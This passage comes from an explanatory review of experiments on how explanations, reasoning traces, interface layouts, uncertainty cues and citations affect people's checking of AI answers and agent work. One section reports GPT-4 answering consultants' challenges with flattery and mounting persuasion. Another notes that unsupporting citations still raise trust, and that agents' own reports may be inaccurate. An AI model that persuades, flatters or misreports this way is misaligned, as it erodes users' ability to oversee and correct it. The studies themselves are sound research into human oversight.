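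score = 700 − 80 × missed payments − 2 × debt repayments as a percentage of income

Her credit record shows one missed payment, and debt repayments take up 55% of her income. Her score is 700 − 80 − 110, or 510. The bank could explain its refusal in any of these ways.

| Form | What the bank tells her |
| --- | --- |
| Formula | The equation above, her score of 510 and the pass mark of 600 |
| List of reasons | "Missed payment on your credit record. Debt repayments too high for your income." |
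| Counterfactual | "We would have approved the loan if your record had shown no missed payment and your debt repayments had been 50% of your income instead of 55%." |

The formula contains everything she needs, though she has to do some algebra to work it out. She might manage that with two inputs, but a real credit model can have hundreds.

The list of reasons gives her enough information to check her bank statement, where she can see that she made the payment. It doesn't show that correcting the record would raise her score only to 590, which is still too low. The order of the reasons also depends partly on whom the lender chooses to compare her with. Compared with someone who has no debts, she loses 110 points for debt and 80 for the missed payment, so debt is the main reason. Compared with a successful applicant whose repayments take up 40% of income, she loses only 30 points for debt,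 so the missed payment comes first. American rules allow lenders to use different comparisons.

Only the counterfactual makes it explicit that the applicant has to do two things. In one sentence, it confirms the concern in her assistant's reasoning trace that fixing the entry might not be enough. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that it would have approved the loan despite the missed payment if her debt repayments had been 10% of her income, which would be of almost no use to her. Someone has to choose which counterfactual to show, preferably one that the applicant can act on.

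A counterfactual can also hide a mistake by presenting the missed payment as a fact when the entry may be wrong. She would do better with both the counterfactual and a short reason that includes the date of the payment and the name of the credit bureau. She still wouldn't learn why one missed payment should lower her score by 80 points, which she would need to know to argue that the rule is unfair. The FCA experiment did not include counterfactuals, so it can't show whether they help people catch mistakes.

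The bank can check that its counterfactual is true by changing the inputs and rerunning the formula. The applicant's assistant can't do this without the formula, so if she asks it what would have got her the loan, it may write a sentence that looks just like the bank's but has the wrong numbers.

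## Experiments on layout, layering and interactive display

Each of the bank's three letters gave the loan applicant different facts. An assistant can also arrange the same facts differently, for example as a plan followed by the working, as a diagram, or as a short answer she can expand. Researchers have tested such arrangements on people looking for mistakes and people waiting for an AI agent to finish a job.

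### Plans, subquestions and plain steps

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step working and a plan that the model then carried out. They kept 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reading that GPT-5 got right in every format. The explanations averaged only about four steps, so the results are weak evidence about long traces. Participants also read text that GPT-5 wrote for display, not its hidden reasoning.

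To test whether people could find mistakes, the researchers planted an error in some of the explanations, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. They checked by hand that each altered explanation contained only one error. Each of the 50 participants then judged one problem in all six formats, with some explanations altered and others not. Participants could pick the faulty step, answer "No error", or say they couldn't tell.

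| Format | Voted most helpful (of 50) | False alarms on sound reasoning | Picked the right step, among people who picked one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special instruction | 3 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of subquestions | 11 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
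| General template, then solution | 7 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

People did best on both measures with plain steps, raising false alarms 7.7% of the time and picking the right step 95.5% of the time. With a plan, the rates were 19.2% and 57.1%.

The difference in false alarms is three answers, which could easily be chance, and Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm. The difference in locating mistakes is harder to dismiss, but only six of the plan explanations contained a planted mistake, so one or two awkward ones could account for much of it. None of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan also chose the right type of mistake, compared with 10 of 21 with plain steps. The mistakes in the plans may have been harder to identify. For example, a false premise in a plan carries over into the working, so a reader could reasonably point to either place.

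People noticed that something was wrong in 22 of 24 flawed explanations with plain steps and 23 of 24 with a plan, so the two formats did about equally well for someone who only wants to know whether to distrust an answer. Someone who wants to repair the answer also needs to know which step failed.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them worse, but the votes only weakly support this. The plan won by only two votes, 32 of the 50 participants chose another format, and five more saw no difference. Plain steps got the most votes (16) for making wrong steps easiest to detect, while the plan got 6. Subquestions got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong, and people did locate mistakes well with them. So the participants seem to have judged the formats fairly well.

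Participants also said they would rely most on plain steps, at 4.04 out of 5. The explanations they rated had no planted mistakes, so the ratings can't show whether trust falls when the AI is wrong. All 50 participants were students recruited in the principal investigator's classes. People with less practice at reading technical material might get more help from a plan.

### At once, after a delay or on request

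Designers can also choose when the reasoning appears. Sun and colleagues divided their 68 participants into three groups. One saw the reasoning together with the AI's answer, one saw it after a short delay, and one had to press a button to see it. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. Trust in the answers hardly varied, at 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 out of 5.

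By contrast, people responded both to flaws in the reasoning and to a single added sentence about the AI's certainty. They accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", 91% when it ended without one, and 84% when the sentence expressed doubt. The researchers added these sentences to both sound and flawed reasoning, so the AI's stated certainty did not indicate whether its reasoning was sound.

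The study was much better at detecting the effects of flaws and certainty than the effect of timing. Every participant saw sound and flawed reasoning with each kind of sentence, which allowed comparisons within each person, but the timing comparison was between separate groups of about 23 people. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12 to +10 percentage points for the button's effect on acceptance, compared with showing the reasoning at once. That range includes effects as large as the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. The study can rule out an increase in trust of much more than half a point on the five-point scale.

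Sun and colleagues calculated that 48 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. That may be true for comparisons within the same person, but a comparison of three separate groups would need well over 100 people to detect an effect of that size.

The button may also have made less difference than it would in an ordinary app, where users aren't tested on the reasoning. After each answer, the researchers asked participants whether the reasoning was correct and consistent with the answer, so from the second question onwards participants had a good reason to press the button.

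### A short version first

One of Sun's participants suggested a compromise: "Show the thinking process in summary then the full version". Designers also call this kind of layered display progressive disclosure. Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed it in *Progressive Disclosure* as a way to explain intelligent systems, after two studies of how people react to explanations.

In the first study, people expected a system that explained itself bit by bit to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the running explanations distracted them and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the system worked. The second study suggested that people may benefit from simpler feedback that hides possible errors.

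These studies are a reason to try layered displays, but they did not establish that layering improves decisions. Hiding possible errors may make a system more pleasant to use, but it could also make decisions worse, because someone who can't see that an answer is doubtful has less reason to reject it. A layered display for the loan applicant should therefore put the doubt about her other debts in the first layer, even though the advice would look simpler without it.

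*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered display for full reasoning traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trace from DeepSeek's R1 into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Users first saw a one-sentence summary of each phase. They could click on a phase to see the shorter stages within it, and click again to see the original text. One version showed the phases as blocks that filled the screen, and the other showed them as a timeline.

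In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model had to find the total. Checking and refinement took up 65% of the steps in R1's trace for this sum, and 88% for a question about the number of years between two events in a passage. A reader who wants to know how the model got its answer can skip most of these steps, but the raw text doesn't mark which ones. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters".

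Each of the 18 participants used the raw text and both layered versions, on different problems.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of people's summaries of the AI's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Workload (median NASA-TLX score, 0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Found where the AI became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

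Workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with raw text, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the layered versions. The time people took did not differ significantly. Some spent time exploring the new display, and the clicking may have offset any time they saved on reading.

The evidence that people understood more is weaker. The researchers asked participants to summarise the AI's strategy, but the layered versions displayed summaries that participants could borrow from. People using the layered versions were also much better at estimating how much of a trace was checking, because those versions showed the percentage. Finding the step where the AI became confident was a harder test, and the timeline group did worse on it than the raw-text group.

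Layers also didn't help people judge the answers better. Felder and colleagues attribute this to the easy questions. The question and the AI's answer were available throughout in a panel at the bottom of the screen, so anyone could work out that Natalia sold 72 clips without opening the trace. A layered display might help more with questions that people can't answer at a glance, but this study could not test that.

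Layering also depends on Gemini summarizing each phase accurately. Readers use the summaries to decide which phases to open, but they can find out that a summary is wrong only by opening that phase. Felder and colleagues linked every summary to the original steps so that people could check, but readers have no reason to check a summary that looks fine.

### Stepping through the reasoning

An interactive display can help people check reasoning as well as navigate it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 125 American university students. Each student judged ten explanations of school maths problems and identified the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

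One group read plain text. A second saw the text one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. A third saw the steps as lines of simplified computer code, and a fourth as a diagram with arrows between the quantities. The reasoning was the same in all four, which makes this a cleaner test of layout than Lim's. Lim's test gave GPT-5 a different instruction for each format, which could also have changed the wording and level of detail.

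| Display | Judged the explanation correctly | Located the mistake | Seconds per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The abstract also describes them as faster, but no two displays differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, locating mistakes and time, which is almost certainly an error for at least two of the three.

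Nine of each student's ten explanations contained a mistake. Someone who called every explanation wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score, so higher scores in the first column could come from greater suspicion rather than better judgement. With only one sound explanation per student, the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

The second column is more convincing, because people can't locate a mistake just by being suspicious. The explanations had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. The diagram's advantage over plain text was also larger in this column, at 19 percentage points compared with 12.

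The interactive displays also showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the explanation, with each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared. A student could therefore see at once when a step used the wrong number. According to Fok and Weld's account, this kind of help with checking should work. A clearer structure alone made no significant difference in the earlier experiment with 80 people, so the matching colours may have mattered more than the tidy steps, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the two separately.

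The students could also have solved these problems themselves, since all had taken maths beyond high school. Colours help people notice that 14 has become 41, but they won't help the loan applicant work out whether the 30-day reporting rule applies to her.

### Watching an agent work

Agents make traces harder to read, because the text keeps arriving while the user waits. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, and one interviewee stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But it often felt like a waste of time, and they mostly found the traces impossible to follow. An interviewee without a technical background said "I don't know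 what it's doing" and "I basically trust it".

Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven looked at their phones or social media. An agent could finish in five seconds or an hour, so they couldn't tell whether leaving was worthwhile.

Experts have similar trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that they mostly understood only what they could see agents produce, such as outputs, file changes and reasoning traces. When an agent asked for permission to act, they relied on rules of thumb about risk and familiarity instead of fully assessing the proposed action.

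Showing more of an agent's work doesn't solve this by itself, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agent failures. To find out whether an agent followed its instructions, users currently have to trust its own report, which may be inaccurate, or read the trace themselves.

### Choices the user never specified

A request to an agent nearly always leaves something out. Suppose the loan applicant asks an agent to dispute the missed payment. The agent has to decide whether to write to one credit bureau or several, and whether to attach the whole bank statement or only the relevant page. A full trace may mention these choices among hundreds of routine steps. A better display might list only the choices.

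Pu and colleagues built a side panel called Sidecar that does this while the agent is working. It picks out decisions that the user's request did not specify and suggests ideas to explore. For example, when someone asks for an app to organise a shared meal, the panel might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Users can also ask the panel questions without interrupting the agent.

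Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with the panel and one without. Half made short videos, and the other half built small web apps.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (median, 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
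| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

While the agent was still working, six participants noticed that it had made a choice they didn't want. One had not realised what kind of game the agent was building, and could step in before it finished. Without the panel, the same participant understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared.

However, participants who stayed on the agent's tab were not necessarily supervising it. Many said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code the agent was writing, so they could miss any choice the panel left out. The researchers measured attention and opinions but not the quality of the finished apps and videos. Five participants also said they engaged with the panel partly because it was new to them.

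Some of the extra mental demand came from useful thinking about the task, and some came from interpreting the panel. Participants coped well with suggestions about the next step but struggled with suggestions that were about later steps or came in quick succession. The right choices to show also depended on the person. A designer with no coding background had no use for a note about an algorithm but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and font.

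*Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a University of Washington study, tested a display that appears after the agent has finished. An agent that analyses data has to make choices, such as whether to leave out unusual values, and another reasonable choice can give a different result. The display shows some of the alternatives the agent did not choose. In an experiment with 48 people, participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own, and they over-relied on the AI less often when they were shown some.

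Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article about the two studies, reports that seeing alternatives reduced people's deference to an agent's extreme result by 0.63 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw alternatives deferred less than about 74% of the people who didn't see them. Reviewing the results also took about 138 seconds longer. The deference figure covers only extreme results, so it doesn't show whether people also became too doubtful of sensible ones.

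Pipeline Mag found that people who saw nine paths did not clearly do better than those who saw three. With only 48 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but three paths are quicker to read. Experts prepared the alternatives in the study, whereas a real product would need the agent to generate them, and the agent can't show an important alternative it has overlooked.

Whether an extra 138 seconds is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a wrong choice would cause. If a wrong choice leads to an hour of rework and the display always exposes it, the display saves time when the agent chooses wrongly in more than about 4% of tasks (138 ÷ 3,600). If the display exposes only a third of wrong choices, the threshold rises to about 12%. Many people would reasonably skip the list for quick jobs that are easy to redo.

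The alternative is to ask the user first, which some coding tools already do. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends previewing the whole task when a request is vague or the consequences are serious. The University of Washington researchers object that an agent can't interrupt the user about every choice, but it could ask only about choices that are hard to reverse. For example, it could ask the loan applicant before sending her bank statement to a company, since she couldn't take the statement back if it went to the wrong one. It wouldn't need to ask about the wording of a draft letter, which she can easily fix after seeing a list of the agent's choices.

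## Experiments that add uncertainty, counterarguments or a pause to think

Designers can make people stop and think before accepting an AI's answer by adding a phrase of doubt, a source or a counterargument, or by making them wait. These changes often lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. But if people also accept fewer right answers, they may only have become more suspicious.

### Phrases of doubt

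*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people on eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". A second group saw impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...". The researchers placed the phrases at random, so a phrase did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

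People shown doubt worded in the first person agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people shown no doubt. They also answered more questions correctly (73% compared with 64%). Doubt worded impersonally had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. All three groups took about two minutes per question. The first-person group was less keen to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

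This looks like better discrimination between right and wrong answers, but the phrases themselves may not have caused it.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group that never saw doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without the phrase | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with the phrase | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without the phrase | 94.8% | 67.2% |
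| Impersonal group, answers with the phrase | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In both groups, people accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones when an answer included the phrase. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was 1.26 without the phrase and 1.29 with it in the first-person group, but fell from 1.18 to 0.91 in the impersonal group. Even on answers without the phrase, the first-person group did better than the group that never saw doubt. Seeing occasional doubt may have made people more careful with every answer, or the first-person group may have started with more careful people. The comparison across groups is also rough, because the figures come from separate statistical models.

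A real assistant could try to express doubt only when it is likely to be wrong. But even if the phrase appeared on every wrong answer and no right ones, the first-person group would still accept 48% of the wrong answers if they reacted as they did here. People might take the phrase more seriously once they learned that it was reliable, but they would first need to find out which answers were wrong.

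People without AI did best, answering 74% of the questions correctly. They also took about half a minute less per question than people who saw the AI's answers with no expression of uncertainty. Adding a few words of uncertainty can't easily make up for an AI that is wrong half the time, and the result might be different with a more accurate one.

### Confidence figures

A percentage can express finer differences than a phrase, but people still have to decide how to use it. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. In one version, it displayed "The AI is X%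 confident in its suggestion" whenever it was unsure. The message made no significant difference to people's decisions or to their opinions of the system.

One reason may be that people don't know how high a probability should be before they follow the advice. In the picture-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a simple rule based on the AI's probabilities did better than the students who saw those probabilities. An app could apply such a rule itself and mark the answers that most need checking.

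The figures also have to be accurate, because people respond to stated certainty even when it is baseless, as Sun and colleagues found.

### Sources and contradictions

A phrase of doubt gives people a reason to check an answer, and they can use a source to do so. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to websites, some with both and some with neither.

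| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Seconds per right answer | Seconds per wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63 | 53 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65 | 63 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 74 | 83 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78 | 86 |

When the AI's answers came with no supporting information, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links helped people tell the two apart, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. With links, people took about 11 seconds longer when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

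Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. People would therefore get more answers right with links alone only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI is right more often than that, they would get more answers right with both links and an explanation, but would catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes than with links alone.

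Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened one, they spent about twice as long on the question and rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they ignored the links. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate.

Sources can also make people trust an answer more even if they never look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages that matched the answer. Some participants instead saw citations from other people's questions.

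People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were irrelevant, though they trusted them more when the citations were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. When people checked irrelevant citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73).

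People who checked citations gave lower ratings in general, perhaps because they were already sceptical. Ding and colleagues did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were right or how long checking took, so their experiment can't show whether citations help people catch mistakes. It does suggest that a developer could gain users' trust with citations that don't support the chatbot's answers.

People can sometimes spot a mistake from the explanation alone, without looking anything up. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted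 itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

People caught more mistakes when there was a contradiction, but they still accepted most of the answers that the accompanying explanations disproved. The contradictions happened to occur in three questions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so it is unclear whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions so that readers don't have to find them.

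### Arguments on both sides

An AI can present the case against its answer instead of expressing doubt. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people who judged whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be misleading. GPT-3.5 gave one group a verdict with an explanation, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. It gave another group one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false, without a verdict.

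| Shown with the claim | Judged correctly when the AI's verdict was right | Judged correctly when the AI's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with the ordinary explanation, arguments on both sides helped people avoid the AI's mistakes but also led them to reject many of its right answers. People agreed with the AI less but were about equally good at telling when it was wrong (d′ was 0.74 with the explanation and 0.76 with both sides). Overall accuracy works out at about 76% with the explanation and 69% with both sides. The two-sided version would give higher accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations also made people more cautious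 than reasoning traces did, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When people explained how they had judged the two arguments, 42% of their reasons were about which side seemed stronger. But GPT-3.5 could make the false side look strong by inventing evidence. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The paragraph supporting it repeated that rank as fact, while the opposing paragraph gave the true rank, fifth, so readers couldn't tell which was right without looking it up.

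In another 27% of the reasons, people had noticed that both paragraphs pointed to the same answer. This was a useful clue, because GPT-3.5 had failed to make a case for the wrong side. A more capable model might argue the wrong side well enough to remove that clue.

The Wikipedia passages gave people something to check, and d′ was a little higher with them, at 0.91. With only 16 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanation and 2.7 minutes with both. Si and colleagues do not give an average time for the two-sided arguments, but people had two paragraphs to read instead of one.

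### Waiting, answering first and asking for advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a pause to avoid jumping to a diagnosis. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they force people to think at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in their meal task. People had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to get it. The researchers first compared the three as a group with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. They then found no significant differences among the three.

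When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing design and 64% without one. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing design and 8% without one. People with no AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm. For the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

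Overall accuracy barely changed, with people finding the right ingredient in 57% of meals instead of 56%. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, people must have followed its right advice slightly less often, at about 67% instead of 72%. But the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from roughly 8 percentage points to 19. This suggests the designs helped people tell right advice from wrong, as well as making them more cautious.

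The wait added 30 seconds to every decision by design. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how long people took with the other two designs.

The average ratings only weakly support the study's conclusion that people liked the most effective designs least. People found the forcing designs more complex, but they wanted to use the system only slightly less (3.62 out of 5, down from 3.78), and the difference was not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could partly reflect differences between people rather than between designs.

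The researchers also used a short questionnaire to split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy thinking hard. The half who enjoyed it more gained more on the full decision, going from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while the other half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the ingredient alone, the two halves gained almost equally, rising from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Only the half who enjoyed thinking hard liked the forcing designs significantly less, so pauses may be easiest to introduce for people who would otherwise think least.

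### A disclaimer, coloured words and a missing answer

Answering a question before seeing an AI's advice does not prevent overreliance. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all 400 participants answered first, but with unmodified advice from GPT-4o they still followed it on logic problems more than half the time when it was bad. The researchers also tested three changes to the advice. One added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", another coloured the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, and the third left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the rest of the advice.

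Each participant did two law-school logic problems and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The table leaves out cases where people already agreed with the AI. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards the AI's.

| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
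| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Coloured words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic problems, people followed bad advice less often with the disclaimer, the coloured words or the missing answer. With the coloured words or the missing answer, they also seemed to follow good advice less often, though those drops were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. None of the three improved that ratio on the jar task, where people who had to work out the missing answer followed good and bad advice equally often.

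The disclaimer did best, which is odd because the same sentence appeared on every answer and could not show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to think again about the problem. The result (p = .04) may also have been luck, since it is for one of three additions, on one of two tasks, with only two logic problems. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see all the time. None of the additions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

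The disclaimer added little reading time. Advice with coloured words took significantly longer to read, and leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the jars, relative to their first attempt. People also rated advice with coloured words as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice. A word can have a low probability just because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, so the colours may have drawn attention to wording instead of mistakes.

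### Questioning the AI

Users can also make themselves pause by asking the AI to justify its answer. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh for MIT's business school, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and sent it 4,339 prompts, about 60 each.

In many of these prompts, the consultants questioned GPT-4's suggestions. It usually kept its original conclusion and added more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them, then used a wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning that we can't rely on people to check AI if the AI persuades them it is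 right.

That goes further than the article's evidence. Walsh describes no comparison group and doesn't report how often the consultants changed their minds, or how often GPT-4 was wrong when it held its position. Defending a right answer is useful to someone who doubts it. The article doesn't establish whether questioning the AI helped the consultants tell good suggestions from bad ones, or how much time the questioning took. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

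Language models can also change their answers too easily. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites several studies in which models changed their answers when users challenged them. Challenging a model that always changes its answer is no more informative than challenging one that never does, because the reply doesn't depend on whether the first answer was right.

The researchers in Walsh's article recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the answer. A user can also ask for something to check. For example, the loan applicant could ask her assistant where the 30-day reporting rule is published, then look for the page and read it herself. If she only asks whether the assistant is sure, she may just get another paragraph defending the rule.

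## What pooled analyses show and what the study designs leave out

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to settle anything alone, and some contradict each other. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies use different scales, researchers first convert each result into a standardised effect:

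effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If it is 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 means explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Explanations compared with bare answers

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) could use only nine of the 393 articles they found. These included 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, between an AI's answer with an explanation and the answer alone. Adding an explanation had an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so explanations may have made no difference. The results varied so much that Schemmer and colleagues calculated the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere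 from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would mean anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled more data, with 68 comparisons from 27 articles and 7,706 people. The average effect was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), which is statistically significant but amounts to only about 1.4 percentage points under the same assumption.

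Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants after the experiment began. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. Leaving out five unusual comparisons hardly changed the overall average but removed most of the variation between studies. Schemmer's very wide range may therefore partly reflect how few studies existed in 2022.

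Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which factors mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag's types did not include reasoning traces, and neither meta-analysis compared longer explanations with shorter ones. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence figures as explanations, while Haag left some confidence figures in the group without explanations.

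### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments to test whether people working with an AI do better than either does alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a self-updating version that covers only generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

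| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pooled estimate for that second comparison, −0.35, comes from only 171 effects because few studies also tested the AI alone.

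In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

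Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on them. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more when the AI gave explanations (p = .002). Both results come from comparing different experiments, and the ones with explanations may also have had a stronger AI or a more suitable task. Haag's analysis is better evidence of what an explanation adds, because it compares people who saw one with people in the same study who didn't.

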